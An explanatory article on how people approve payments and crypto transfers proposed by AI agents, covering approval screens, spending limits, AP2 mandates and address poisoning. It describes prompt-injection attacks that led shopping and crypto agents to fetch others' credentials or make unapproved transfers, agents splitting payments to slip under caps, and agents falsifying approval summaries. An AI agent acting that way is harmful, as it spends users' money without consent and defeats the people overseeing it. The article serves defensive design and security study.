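# Human approval of transactions proposed by AI agents: what approvers can verify and how approval screens mislead them

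## How a transaction passes from an agent to a human approver

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read email, fill in forms and operate other software. Some agents now prepare payments, purchases and cryptocurrency transfers. Because mistakes in these transactions cost money, companies often make their agents pause beforehand and wait for a person to accept or refuse the action. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found a step of this kind in 15 of them. Several of the 21 are coding assistants, where the person approves a command or a file change, but approval works in much the same way for money. The approver is the person who must accept a transaction before it takes effect, and the proposal is the exact transaction the agent puts forward, with all its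 fields.

Suppose a small firm's bookkeeper tells an agent to pay the paper supplier's $4,200 invoice, which is due on Friday. The agent opens the email, reads the attached invoice, finds the account number and fills in a transfer. The bookkeeper gets a message on her phone, looks it over and taps a button, and the money leaves the firm's account. The payment has five stages and can go wrong between any two of them, although she experiences it as a single event.

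### The five stages

The payment begins with the user's intent. Here, the bookkeeper wants to pay this supplier this sum once. Her instruction, "pay the invoice", leaves much of that intent unstated. She did not say that the money should go to the account the firm paid last month, because it did not occur to her that it could go to another. Wang and colleagues argue that users' instructions are rarely precise enough to serve as a standard for judging what an agent does, and hers is not precise enough either.

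The agent uses the instruction and the invoice to write the proposal, which includes a payee, an account number, an amount, a currency and a date. Commercial products already do this. Ramp, which sells bill-payment software, has a beta feature that reads invoices as they arrive by email and turns the eligible ones into draft bills. It can also convert some drafts into bills automatically, but those bills still go through the customer's usual approval process.

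The approver then sees the approval screen, which is whatever they read on a computer, phone or signing device before accepting. The screen may show either the fields of the proposal or an agent-written summary, and the two can look alike. An agent-written summary is a description that the agent composed or took from text it had read.

If the approver accepts, a device or a bank's server records the acceptance. In cryptocurrency, this record is always a digital signature. The bank or payment network then executes the transfer, which can happen some time later. For eligible invoices, for example, Ramp's software will create a virtual card for the exact amount and enter its details in the vendor's payment portal on the due date.

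Cryptocurrency products follow the same sequence. The French company Ledger released a toolkit for agents on July 16, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ledger launches Agent Stack to keep AI agents away from crypto keys* (2026). Ledger says one of its tools lets an agent queue a structured request, which the owner later approves or rejects on a separate device. Ledger calls the request an "intent", but in the terms used above it is a proposal, because the agent writes it and may get it wrong.

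People sometimes approve a purchase before the agent has a finished proposal. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes two modes in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard for purchases by agents. In one, the shopper is present and approves a specific cart. In the other, a shopper who will be absent approves a broader purchasing intent within stated bounds, and the agent fills the cart afterwards. This second mode is a standing grant, meaning one approval that covers later transactions, and the person who gives it may never see the individual proposals.

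### Keys, signatures and transfers that cannot be undone

A signing key, or private key, is a secret number. To sign a document or transaction, a computer calculates a digital signature from the data and the key and attaches it to the data. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without learning the private key. If even one digit of a transaction's amount changes after signing, the check fails.

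Transactions can be long, so software usually signs a transaction hash, a short fingerprint of the transaction that changes if any field changes. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies the same idea to agents' actions in general. Its system puts the agent's request into a standard form and computes its fingerprint, and the user's phone signs a challenge that commits to that fingerprint. A person who sees only the hash can't tell who gets the money, though a computer can use it to compare two transactions.

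A blockchain is a ledger of transfers that many computers keep in agreement, with no bank in charge. Some blockchains also store smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move funds. To pay through a smart contract, a user sends it an instruction, and the contract's code determines the effect. A cryptocurrency wallet manages the keys used to sign transactions. *SoK* (Homoliak and Perešíni, 2024) describes a hardware wallet as a separate device that the keys never leave, which signs transactions and displays their details for the owner to verify. It also lists models with no display, which give the owner nothing to check. A multisignature wallet moves funds only after a set number of key holders have signed, such as two out of three.

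The bookkeeper's mistake is harder to undo on a blockchain than at a bank. Banks keep the records of a transfer and can correct them. Her bank can stop a payment it has not yet sent. After that, it can ask the receiving bank to return the money, which may work while the money is still in the recipient's account. On a blockchain, no institution has the authority to reverse a transaction. Algithami (2026) explains in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* that reversing a finalized transaction would violate the assumptions on which the participating computers agree about the ledger, and that whoever holds the private key controls the assets. The recipient can still choose to send the money back, and the issuers of some tokens can freeze them.

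A review of earlier studies in *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (Qin and Duan, 2026) found that wallet users often mistakenly assume a transfer is reversible. The chatbot for cryptocurrency investors presented in *Coinvisor* (2025) leaves the final decision on every trade to the user because the model might misread a complicated command and nobody could undo the result.

### Four gaps

Between each stage and the next there is a gap, a place where the two can differ. Using the same invoice:

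| Gap | What it would look like |
|---|---|
| Intent to proposal | The agent fills in $42,000, or the account number of a stranger |
| Proposal to screen | The proposal names the stranger's account, and the screen says "paper supplier" |
| Screen to signature | The screen shows the correct transfer, but the computer passes a different one to the signing device |
| Signature to execution | The bookkeeper signs the right instruction, and conditions change before the network processes it, so that the supplier receives less |

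Kodathala and colleagues locate the failures of approval in the last three rows, which cover what the screen shows, what the device signs and what the system then executes. The gap between intent and proposal is harder to close by engineering, because a program can compare a proposal with a signed transaction field by field but has no record of what the bookkeeper wanted. AP2's signatures, for instance, are strong evidence of the facts they cover, but *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that they do not show whether the signed cart matched the person's request. *RAILS* (2026) describes the same problem from the side of the payment system. The authorization can be valid, the merchant honest and the goods delivered exactly as ordered, and the user still loses because the agent ordered the wrong thing.

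An approval screen can most easily differ from the proposed transaction when the agent writes the description itself. Trusted rendering fixes this by generating the screen from the proposal's fields with code the agent cannot change. Even an accurate screen doesn't help if the signing device receives different data, as happened in the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

The last gap, between preview and execution, is less familiar because people tend to think of a signed instruction as settled. Before signing, a wallet may run a trial of the transaction and preview its result. By the time the real transaction runs, a price may have moved, or the owner of a smart contract may have replaced its code. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) calls this "state drift" and tests defenses against it in 260 scripted scenarios, 50 of which involved harmful drift. A guard that relied only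 on the trial run stopped none of the 50, and a fixed list of permitted contracts and recipients missed 40. Ghosh built the scenarios, so the figures are weak evidence of how often drift harms anyone in practice, but they do show why a transaction can end badly even when its preview was correct.

### "What you see is what you sign"

The worry that a person might sign something other than what the screen shows is older than AI agents. Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?* traces the phrase "what you see is what you sign" to 1998 and to the company's own founder, Peter Landrock, and chief technology officer, Torben Pedersen. Legislators were then giving digital signatures legal force, so it mattered whether people had seen the text that their signatures would bind them to in court. The European Union adopted its directive on electronic signatures in December 1999, and the United States followed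 with a federal law in 2000.

A signing system has this property if it shows the signer everything the signature will cover, in a form the signer can understand, and then signs exactly that. *What You See Is What You Sign* (Scheibelhofer, 2001) gives a simple example of failure, in which a document contains white text on a white background and the signer commits to words that never appeared. It proposes separating a document's content from the instructions for displaying it, and having a trusted authority certify those instructions, so that whoever writes a contract cannot influence how it looks to the signer. Trusted rendering applies much the same principle to agents.

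Schneier (2000), in *Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures*, objected to the word "signature". He had signed thousands of electronic documents without ever performing the signing calculation himself. He wrote, "I am not signing anything; my computer is." A rogue program could display one message and sign another. Keeping the key in a secure module would not prevent this, because the module still depends on the untrusted computer for its input and output. The mathematics therefore establishes that a key signed certain data, but not that the key's owner saw the data or agreed to it. Schneier's remedy was a small trusted computer with its own screen and keyboard, much like a hardware wallet. He added that security would then depend on that device's hardware and software rather than on the mathematics.

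By 2002 researchers had found subtler failures. Kain and colleagues showed that documents in common office and web formats could display different content after signing while the signature stayed valid, and Jøsang and colleagues found that a substituted font could make a signed document ambiguous. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, called the slogan "what you see is what you sign" "intrinsically wrong", because people see only one representation of the bits that a computer signs. They also complained that the term had no clear definition, and proposed that what the signer sees and what any later verifier sees must always have the same meaning. Jøsang and Alfayyadh, in *Robust WYSIWYS*, pointed out that a manipulated computer can make people legally liable for things they never accepted, or let them escape liability for things they did accept.

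A user can also sign exactly what an accurate screen shows and still not know what will happen. Scheibelhofer wanted signing software to check whether the user could read the language of the document, and cryptocurrency has made it harder for users to understand what they sign. Qin and Duan surveyed 50 wallet users, three quarters of whom had more than a year's experience, and many of them described instructions to smart contracts as "opaque" or "developer-only".

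The early literature was mostly concerned with a virus on the signer's computer or a document written by someone dishonest. An agent, however, often both writes the transaction and controls the chat window or terminal where the approval request appears, so Kodathala and colleagues treat the agent itself as the untrusted party.

### Three reasons a proposal can be wrong

The agent may have made a mistake, such as misreading a decimal point, choosing the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names, or working from a badly configured address book. In one *RAILS* example, which involves no attack, a purchasing agent reads a specification, decides that a $40,000 part meets it, and releases the payment. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) lists among its references a 2026 Cointelegraph article with a headline about an agent that "accidentally" sent $442,000 to a beggar.

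What the agent read may also have misled it. Prompt injection is text planted in an email, web page or other source to redirect the agent, and it works because a language model takes in instructions and ordinary content through the same channel. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested shopping agents built on AP2 by altering only the product descriptions. In 90% of attempts the agent fetched another user's payment credentials, and in 56% it assembled a validly signed cart that differed from what the user had seen. A misled agent can therefore cause the later gaps as well as the one between intent and proposal. The agents ran on Gemini Flash-Lite, the small models that AP2's sample code specifies by default, and larger models may do better or worse.

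The remaining possibility is that an attacker controls the agent's software or the computer it runs on. The attacker can then write the proposal, the summary and anything else that computer displays.

Approval is meant to catch all three, though in different ways. Ledger markets its device as a safeguard against agents that hallucinate, misunderstand instructions or fall for prompt injection, and says that a compromised agent can request a signature but cannot produce one. If the problem is an error or a planted instruction, an approver who reads a truthful screen and remembers what she asked for has a reasonable chance of catching it. The agent's explanation is little help, since it probably repeats the mistake or the planted story. Louck and colleagues also rely on the user to catch their third attack, which succeeded 73.3% of the time. It leaves no trace that automatic checks could find,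 so their defence shows the user the unauthorized spending for confirmation.

If her computer is compromised, the bookkeeper may check every field and still approve a transaction she never saw. To prevent this, the attacker must be unable to control either the screen or the signing key, and the approval must cover exactly the transaction that executes.

The approval step is not designed to stop a bad payment that the bookkeeper herself wants to make. If a fraudster's invoice has already convinced her, the agent proposes what she wants, the screen shows it accurately and the bank carries it out, so none of the four gaps exists. Kodathala and colleagues likewise exclude from their threat model a person who knowingly approves a harmful action that the screen displays accurately.

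## Choosing which transactions need a person's approval

An approval step can catch only the payments sent to it, and few companies want to send them all. A bookkeeper who has to confirm each $12 box of envelopes will soon stop reading the requests. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), warns that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals", while sending none leaves the agent without bounds. Someone therefore has to write rules in advance for which payments a person sees.

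### Four levels of permission

As a baseline, AWS suggests that agents read data on their own and that one reviewer approve low-risk changes. Financial transactions fall into its strictest group, along with deletions and messages to outsiders. These may need one reviewer, several, or approval through a separate channel. A firm that pays many small bills will probably want to divide its payments more finely. With invented amounts, the rules for the bookkeeper's agent might look like this:

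| What the agent wants to do | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Read invoices, check the balance, draft a payment | The agent alone |
| Pay a known supplier $200 or less | The agent, within a daily total |
| Pay more than $200, or pay anyone new | The bookkeeper |
| Pay more than $10,000, or change these rules | The bookkeeper and the owner |

Changing the rules belongs in the last row because a cap doesn't limit an agent that can raise it. Requiring a second approver protects the firm when one approver is careless, deceived or dishonest, provided the two check separately, but it adds delay. If nobody answers a request, AWS recommends passing it to another reviewer or falling back on a safe default, which usually means blocking the action. Blocking payment of an invoice due on Friday may result in a late fee.

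Ordinary code should decide which transactions need a person's approval. AWS advises against relying on a language model that has read the same untrusted content as the agent, since a planted instruction could cause it to mark a payment as low-risk. The model may suggest a classification, but fixed rules should recheck it.

Fixed rules can also fail if they depend on what the agent reports. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway, a program on a separate machine that receives each action the agent requests and allows it, refuses it or asks for approval. It asks for approval when, among other cases, the agent is acting without an instruction from the user. But the agent supplies that information, so the researchers do not count this rule as a defense. The amount is more reliable because the gateway reads it from the proposal that will execute. The gateway accepts only one amount and one currency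 per proposal, and never adds amounts together, so that a large payment cannot be counted as a small one.

### Amount caps and cumulative limits

An amount cap is easy to write and explain, and it limits what any single mistake can cost. It would have caught the decimal error that turned $4,200 into $42,000. In cryptocurrency, however, a rule that checks only the amount transferred misses instructions that move nothing today but permit a smart contract to withdraw funds later.

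A cap on each payment also doesn't limit the total. Suppose the firm's only rule is that payments over $200 need approval, and a planted instruction tells the agent to send $900 to a stranger. If the agent sends five payments of $180, the whole $900 leaves without the bookkeeper seeing any of it. Kodathala and colleagues call this threshold splitting. It can also happen without an attacker, for instance when an agent wrongly treats a payment as failed and keeps retrying it.

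A cumulative limit counts what the agent has spent over a period. By default, the researchers' gateway permits $200 or five actions in 600 seconds before requiring approval again. The first $180 payment goes through. The second would bring the total to $360, so the gateway stops it and requests the bookkeeper's approval, and the bookkeeper learns of the problem after losing $180 instead of $900. Spreading the payments over several sessions doesn't help the attacker, because the gateway counts everything done for that user except reading. The five-action limit catches a run of payments too small to reach $200.

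A patient attacker can still get around a ten-minute window. One payment of $180 every ten minutes never breaks the limit, but over a day it adds up to 144 payments and $25,920. If the firm adds a limit of $500 a day, the third payment would bring the total to $540, so it goes to the bookkeeper. The firm still needs the ten-minute limit to catch bursts of payments that are too small to exceed the daily one. If the daily total resets at midnight, the agent can spend the full allowance just before and again just after. A rolling total over the previous 24 hours prevents this.

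The drawback of cumulative limits is that legitimate purchases count toward them. If the firm's small purchases usually come to $450 a day, a $500 limit will interrupt the bookkeeper on every busy day. If she raises it to $2,000 to avoid the interruptions, an attacker can spend about $1,550 on an ordinary day without her approval. The software must also keep a running total that the agent cannot alter, which is a weak point in practice.

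### Rules about who gets paid

A list of permitted payees stops the $180 payments to a stranger from the first one, because the rule does not depend on amount or timing. For a firm that pays the same twenty suppliers every month, this may be the most useful rule. It is much less useful for a shopping agent whose purpose is to find new sellers. It also does not check whether a listed supplier is receiving the right sum for the right goods.

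Adding a payee to an approved list can raise the total an agent may spend. Dakota, whose payment software lets customers set spending rules for agents, explains in its documentation that each payee may have a separate budget. At $500 per payee, ten payees let the agent spend $5,000, and an eleventh raises this to $5,500 although nobody has approved a higher amount. Dakota therefore refuses to add a payee unless the rule also has an overall ceiling on the amount or number of payments. Replacing a payee counts as adding one, because the new payee starts with an unspent budget. Customers can remove payees freely, since this can only lower what the agent may spend.

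A first-time-payee check is a less strict version of the list. The agent may propose paying anyone, but the first payment to each new recipient needs approval. Requests become less frequent as the firm's usual suppliers are approved, so the rule takes little of the approvers' time. But that first decision matters a great deal. If a bookkeeper approves a $5 payment to an unfamiliar account without checking it, only the other limits can stop later payments to that account.

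The rule also has to define "new" carefully. If a fraudulent invoice gives a real supplier's name with a different account number, the rule will detect the change only if it checks the account number. When a proposal has more than one recipient, Kodathala and colleagues' gateway checks each one, so it can detect an unfamiliar payee even if the others are familiar.

### Standing grants

A standing grant spares the approver repeated requests for the same thing. AWS calls such grants useful for "genuinely routine operations" but notes that they move human judgment from the time of each action to the time of the grant. A bookkeeper who lets the agent pay the internet bill every month has to consider, when giving permission, what might go wrong with payments months later.

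AWS recommends limiting each grant of approval to a specific operation or resource and letting the approver revoke it. High-risk operations should either be ineligible for such grants or need renewed confirmation at set intervals. AWS rules out grants that approve every future operation of a type, because they remove human oversight of those operations.

The gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues follows a stricter version of this. When a user ticks "allow similar" on a payment, the gateway writes the grant from the approved proposal, with no input from the agent. The recipient and account stay fixed, and only the amount (up to a cap) and short free text may vary. The grant also has an expiry, a maximum number of uses and a maximum total. Any request that would cross the cumulative limit goes back to the user, even if the grant is valid.

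The researchers tested an attack that tries to use a grant for a different recipient. They used programs with assumed error rates in place of human approvers. The attack always worked when approvals did not name a specific transaction. With the strict grants, it never worked against a program that read the main fields of each request. Without grants, the same program received the altered payment as an ordinary new request and missed the changed recipient 20% of the time.

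Grants had the opposite effect on a program that approved 30% of requests without reading them. The attack's success rate rose from 30% without grants to 70% with them, because carelessly approving a grant also approved its later uses for as long as the grant lasted. These figures come from 20 trials each and don't measure how often people are careless, but a person who carelessly approved a grant would also be approving its later uses.

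### Where AP2 puts the person

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) turns limits of this kind into signed records, called mandates, that merchants and payment companies can check. The Paypers reports that Google published version 0.2 as it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for its login standards. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the money. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a closed mandate authorizes one finished purchase, while an open mandate sets conditions for a later one.

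When the user is present, the agent assembles a cart and the merchant signs it. The agent passes the cart to a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code without a language model. The user sees the cart there and approves it. The company that supplies the card or account details checks the payment mandate before releasing them, and the merchant checks that the checkout mandate matches the cart it signed. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows the maker of the shopping agent to provide the trusted surface inside its own app. The user then depends on that company to keep the agent away from the screen.

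The documentation illustrates the user-absent mode with a shopper who wants a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The agent must repeat back what it thinks she wants, and she confirms with a fingerprint or a similar check. The agent writes that summary itself, so her protection comes from the conditions she signs, such as a budget and a list of permitted payees. The open mandates also contain the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent.

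Once the price drops, the agent signs the closed mandates itself, without anyone reviewing the cart. The merchant checks the purchase against the user's conditions, and the payment companies check the payment against them. If the merchant can't tell what the user wanted, perhaps because she named no particular product, it can require her to return and confirm. The specification recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

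Kodathala and colleagues tested these signed limits in 2026 by running the checks in AP2's reference code. The limits held against every attack they ran. An agent could not switch a payment to another payee or currency. A misleading display name did not redirect the money either, because the code matches permitted payees by merchant identifier.

AP2's sample approval card was weaker because it displays a name the merchant chooses, while the signature covers the merchant's identifier. The code doesn't limit the name's length or handle invisible characters. Two merchants can therefore look the same, and a user who reads "Paper Supplier" might validly authorize a payment to a different merchant using that name. The researchers found this by reading the card's code and did not run it. They consider it a flaw in the sample, not a break of the signed mandate, and note that the specification already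 calls for a trusted surface.

They also found that an AP2 budget is cumulative only if the company using the code stores earlier payments and adds them up. Otherwise, two payments of $150 can both pass under a $200 budget, which is another case of threshold splitting. The specification forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one, but this rule relies on the agent to comply, and the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. AP2 also lets users authorize repeated payments, such as one a month up to twelve times. A signature can prove that the user set this limit, but the specification states that checking whether a payment is within it requires a record of earlier uses.

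### Verifiable Intent

In March 2026, Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent, a companion system developed with Google to record what the user authorized (Fourez, 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*). It links the cardholder's identity, the instructions given to the agent and the purchase in one tamper-resistant record. The FIDO Alliance describes a biometric step that the consumer must complete before the agent can buy anything. Each company receives only the part of the record it needs.

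The person gives approval at much the same points as in AP2. If she is present, the record confirms that she approved the cart. If she is absent, it contains her conditions, and Fourez says merchants can use it to judge whether to ask her for further confirmation. Her device signs both kinds of approval. According to a copy of the project's technical description at Ecosyste.ms, approval of a finished purchase lasts about 15 minutes, and approval of conditions lasts between 24 hours and 30 days. Thirty days is a long time for an agent to hold spending authority, and the budget and payee list then matter far more than the strength of the signature.

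Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says that AP2 defines how users express and share their authorization, while Verifiable Intent provides evidence of it. Fourez says this evidence gives consumers "peace of mind". The evidence should help a bank settle a dispute about whether the user set a $100 limit but, like AP2's signatures, it helps less if the agent bought the wrong shoes.

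### Agents that draft and people who sign

Some products avoid most of these rules by giving the agent no power to pay. With Ledger's toolkit, for example, the owner confirms an agent's requests on a separate device. SC Media's *Ledger launches open-source toolkit for secure AI agents* (2026) reports that agents built with the toolkit can still read balances on their own. The toolkit also uses the same confirmation for access to services such as GitHub, where developers store code, and the password manager 1Password. For institutions, Ledger also offers tools that enforce policies through the hardware and work with multisignature wallets.

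In AP2's user-absent mode, an agent can complete a purchase with its own key, within conditions that other companies check. An agent that only drafts transactions has no such key, so a badly chosen threshold or a missing running total cannot release any money. But the owner has to deal with every transfer, however small. That is reasonable for someone who moves cryptocurrency twice a month but a poor fit for an agent that makes hundreds of small payments a day.

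Amazon's tools for building agents support a similar division outside cryptocurrency. AWS describes a setting that pauses an agent before a chosen action and sends the action's name and exact values to the application. The application then shows these to the user and asks them to approve or reject the action. Another setting returns the whole action to the application, which can check, change or refuse it. In both cases, the application's developer decides what the user sees.

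### Payments the rules let through

Requiring approval for some actions does not prevent harm from actions that the rules allow without it. Kodathala and colleagues replayed 609 combinations of a user's task and a planted instruction, using a program as the approver. The program compared each requested action with the user's task, on a screen that the agent could not falsify. About 3% of the attacks still succeeded, and these consisted only of actions that the rules allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

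Fetching a web page can expose an agent to planted instructions, and the request itself can carry private information to whoever runs the site. Most rules would still let an agent fetch pages without approval. The rules also cover only actions that pass through the software that applies them. If the agent has another way to pay, such as a card number saved in a browser, an approval threshold in the accounting system doesn't apply to those payments.

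For payments, the firm can calculate the most an agent could spend without approval. An agent with a $500 daily allowance can spend $15,000 in a 30-day month without asking the bookkeeper, even if every rule works as intended. Whether that is acceptable depends on how soon the bookkeeper would notice the missing money in the bank statement.

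## What an approver can confirm from the transaction, and what stays unknown

When a payment does reach the bookkeeper, she can check it using only what the transaction contains and what she can find out elsewhere. The contents of a bank's payment form are fairly obvious, but those of a cryptocurrency transaction are not, so this section explains its fields one by one.

Suppose the firm owes a supplier $25,000 and the supplier has asked for USDC, a token that its issuer, Circle, redeems for one US dollar. The agent reads the invoice and proposes a transfer on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs smart contracts. USDC is a smart contract that records how much each address holds. The firm pays by instructing the contract to subtract 25,000 from the firm's balance and add it to the supplier's.

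The outer recipient of the transaction is therefore the USDC contract. The outer value is zero because that field records only ether, Ethereum's own currency. The supplier's address and the amount are in a separate field called "data".

### The same payment in three forms

| Form | What the approver reads |
|---|---|
| Raw | To: the USDC contract's address. Value: 0. Data: a9059cbb, then 24 zeros, the 40 characters of the supplier's address, 55 zeros and 5d21dba00 |
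| Decoded | Function: transfer. To: the supplier's address. Value: 25000000000 |
| Plain sentence | Send 25,000 USDC to the supplier's address |

Ethereum software usually displays data in hexadecimal, which uses the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f. The first eight characters identify the function, which is the operation the contract should perform. The address and the amount follow in two blocks of 64 characters, with zeros filling the unused space. The amount, 5d21dba00, is 25,000,000,000 in ordinary digits. The contract counts in millionths of a USDC (the token has "six decimals"), so this is 25,000 USDC.

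The raw version is accurate, but a bookkeeper who reads only its first two fields would conclude that the firm is sending zero dollars, and that the recipient isn't the supplier. Spending rules that check only those fields can fail too. A $200 cap on the outer value would let this payment through, and a payee list that checks the outer recipient would treat every USDC payment as going to the same payee. Software has to decode the data before it applies either rule.

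A bookkeeper who accepts the raw version is blind signing, which means signing data that their device does not show in readable form. Clear signing shows the data in readable fields on the signing device. The wallet maker imToken points out that even someone who looks carefully at the screen is blind signing if it doesn't show enough for an informed decision.

To decode the data, a wallet needs the contract's interface, which lists its functions and their inputs. Many wallets skip this step, according to *Introduction to ERC-7730* by Sourcify, a project that publishes the source code of contracts. Describing the transaction in a plain sentence takes more information than decoding provides. *ERC-7730*, a standard for readable approval screens published by Ethereum Improvement Proposals, explains that developers choose function names for other developers, and that a whole number in the data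 might be an amount, a percentage or a date. To display an amount, the wallet also needs the token's symbol and number of decimals.

### Who gets the money

The transaction contains the supplier's full address but no name. The money will go to whoever controls the key for that address. Ethereum has no register of owners, and anyone can create an address by generating a key, without permission or proof of identity.

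If the screen shows "Paper Supplier", the wallet took that name from a source outside the transaction, such as the bookkeeper's own address book or the Ethereum Name Service, which maps readable names to addresses. A name service record shows which address a name points to, but not which business registered the name.

Comparing the address with the invoice confirms that the agent copied it correctly, but the two will also match if a fraudster wrote the invoice. The bookkeeper can do better by calling the supplier on a number the firm already had, or by finding an earlier payment to the same address that the supplier acknowledged. The supplier could also sign a message with the address's key, which would prove that the signer controls the address, but the bookkeeper would still need a reason to believe the signer is the supplier.

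### Look-alike addresses

Few people read all 40 characters of an address. Wallets often show only the first and last few, and people compare those. Each hexadecimal character carries four bits, so someone who checks four characters at each end has checked 8 of the 40, or 32 of 160 bits.

Checking eight of an address's 40 characters is a good guard against accidents, since a random wrong address would pass about once in 4.3 billion tries. But an attacker can generate addresses until one passes, and Bitquery's *Address poisoning on Ethereum* puts the time at about 43 seconds on one gaming graphics card. Matching three characters at the front and four at the back takes about three seconds. Each further character multiplies the work by 16, so matching 12 would take about 33 days at the same speed. No attacker can match all 40 characters, which software can compare instantly.

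In address poisoning, a scammer gets a look-alike address into the victim's transaction history and waits for the victim to copy it. An agent that looks up the supplier's address in old transactions could copy the look-alike too, and a bookkeeper who compares only the first and last characters would then approve the payment.

Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, examined every Ethereum transfer in the 12 months to July 31, 2026. It found that attackers targeted about 8 million wallets with look-alike addresses, and that 1,635 people sent money to one, losing $76.1 million in total. The median theft was $300, and the two largest thefts made up 82% of the total.

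The largest was a payment of almost $50 million on December 19, 2025. The victim had paid the intended address fourteen times before, always sending a small test first. This time the victim sent the test to the correct address, but 26 minutes later sent the main sum to a look-alike that had appeared in the wallet's history after the test. The look-alike matched only the first three and last four characters of the correct address. A successful test payment helps only if the main payment goes to the same address.

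Bitquery's first published count, $22.3 million, missed this theft because it required four matching characters at each end. The company corrected the count on October 11, 2026. To rule out coincidence, it repeated the new count using characters from the middle of each address, which attackers have no reason to copy. It found no such matches in wallets that had paid 1,000 addresses or fewer, and it kept the stricter rule for busier wallets.

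The problem also appears in earlier measurements. *Blockchain Address Poisoning*, which covered two years on the Ethereum and BSC blockchains, found 270 million attempts, of which 6,633 succeeded, with losses of at least $83.8 million. For Ethereum alone, Etherscan's *Address Poisoning Attacks Are Rising on Ethereum* reports losses of at least $79.3 million between July 2022 and June 2024. Bitquery's figure for a single year is nearly as high, though one payment accounts for about two thirds of it.

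Address poisoning attempts became much cheaper in December 2025, when an upgrade cut Ethereum's fees roughly sixfold. Blockaid's *Address Poisoning* reports 3.4 million attempts in January 2026, up from 628,000 in November.

Bitquery estimates that a warning at signing would catch only about one theft in six, because the look-alike address has usually been in the transaction history for days. It recommends that wallets hide suspicious entries from the history instead. The estimate seems to assume that the warning covers only look-alikes that arrived in the last hour, since 16% of thefts happened within an hour of the look-alike's arrival. A wallet that compares each new recipient with every address the firm has paid should also catch older look-alikes.

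The safest source for an address is a saved list that outsiders can't add to. The firm's own accounts belong on that list too, because in 28% of the thefts the attacker had imitated the victim's deposit address at an exchange.

### How much, and in what asset

The transaction only partly specifies the amount. It contains the number 25,000,000,000, but the wallet has to get USDC's six decimals from the token contract or a list. Many tokens have 18 decimals, and if the wallet wrongly used 18 here, the bookkeeper would see 0.000000025 USDC and might approve the payment as a harmless test.

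The transaction also doesn't contain a price. This hardly matters for USDC, because one token is worth about a dollar, but for other tokens an approver needs an outside price to judge what the quantity is worth. imToken describes an attack in which planted instructions led AI agents to transfer 3 billion DRB tokens, worth roughly $150,000 to $200,000.

The asset is easier to confirm. It depends on the network and the outer recipient, which is the token contract. The bookkeeper, or preferably her wallet, can compare the contract's address with the USDC address Circle publishes. The name on the screen is much weaker evidence, since anyone can create a contract and call it USDC. Bitquery found 38,691 contracts that copied the names of major coins.

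If the agent pays the supplier in a worthless copy of USDC, the firm keeps its real USDC and still owes the money. The firm would lose more money by buying a copy, or by sending a valuable token that the screen labels as a cheap one. Ekubo's *Review requests*, the documentation of a wallet that accepts requests from agents, describes a strict defense. The wallet takes token names only from a list that the owner has confirmed, and shows every other token as a bare address. The owner sees more bare addresses as a result, but never a name that the token's creator made up.

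The transaction also contains a number that identifies the network. USDC exists on several blockchains, and a supplier who expects payment on one may be unable to find or access money sent on another. Qin and Duan found that 78% of the wallet users they surveyed checked the amount and 71% checked the recipient's address, but few checked the network or the expiry time.

### The function, and permission to take money later

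The eight characters at the start of the data are a short fingerprint of the function's name and the types of its inputs. A wallet can compute the fingerprint of "transfer" and check whether it matches. The contract's code determines what the function does. Many specialists have read USDC's code, but perhaps nobody has read the code of a contract created last week. Some contracts also let their owner replace the code without changing the address.

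Of the elements Qin and Duan asked about, users found function names the hardest to understand. Skipping them is unsafe, because an approver who checks only the address and the amount can't tell the supplier's payment from a call to another common function, "approve". Both calls would have the same outer recipient, an outer value of zero, and an address and an amount in the same positions in the data. But the "approve" call would let whoever controls that address withdraw up to 25,000 USDC from the firm's account at any time, instead of sending the money immediately.

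Such a permission, called an allowance, normally lasts until the spender uses it up or the firm cancels it with another transaction. Applications often request an unlimited allowance so that they do not have to request another later. Ekubo's wallet labels unlimited allowances as such and adds a warning.

The bookkeeper can confirm from the function that the proposed transfer grants no lasting permission. The transfer doesn't show which allowances the firm granted last year, but a wallet can look them up on the blockchain. Ethereum now also lets an account delegate control to a contract's code, which goes further than an allowance. *How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum* (Tomlin, 2026) reports that the thieves who robbed the exchange Binance in October 2026 relied partly on this feature.

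### Until when

An ordinary Ethereum transfer has no expiry date. Each transaction carries a sequence number, and the network accepts only one transaction with each number from a given account. A signed payment that gets stuck, perhaps because the fee was too low, remains valid until another transaction with the same number takes its place. If the agent treats the payment as failed and proposes it again under a new number, both payments may go through, and the supplier would receive 50,000 USDC. The bookkeeper would need to check the account's pending transactions to catch the duplicate, because the second proposal looks like any other.

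Other functions do have time limits. For example, a trade on a cryptocurrency exchange contract may include a deadline after which the contract rejects it. The deadline appears in the data as a count of seconds since the start of 1970, so somebody has to convert it to a date and time.

### Signed messages and EIP-712

Some approvals on Ethereum are signed messages that the signer doesn't send to the network. With a "permit", for example, a token owner signs a message that grants an allowance, and the spender submits it to the token contract later.

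Wallets used to show only a hash for many such messages. Snake Charmers' *web3.py Patterns* explains that a signer can't tell by looking at a hash whether the message is harmless or lets an attacker move the signer's tokens. When several people must sign the same message, though, they can compare hashes to confirm that they all received the same one.

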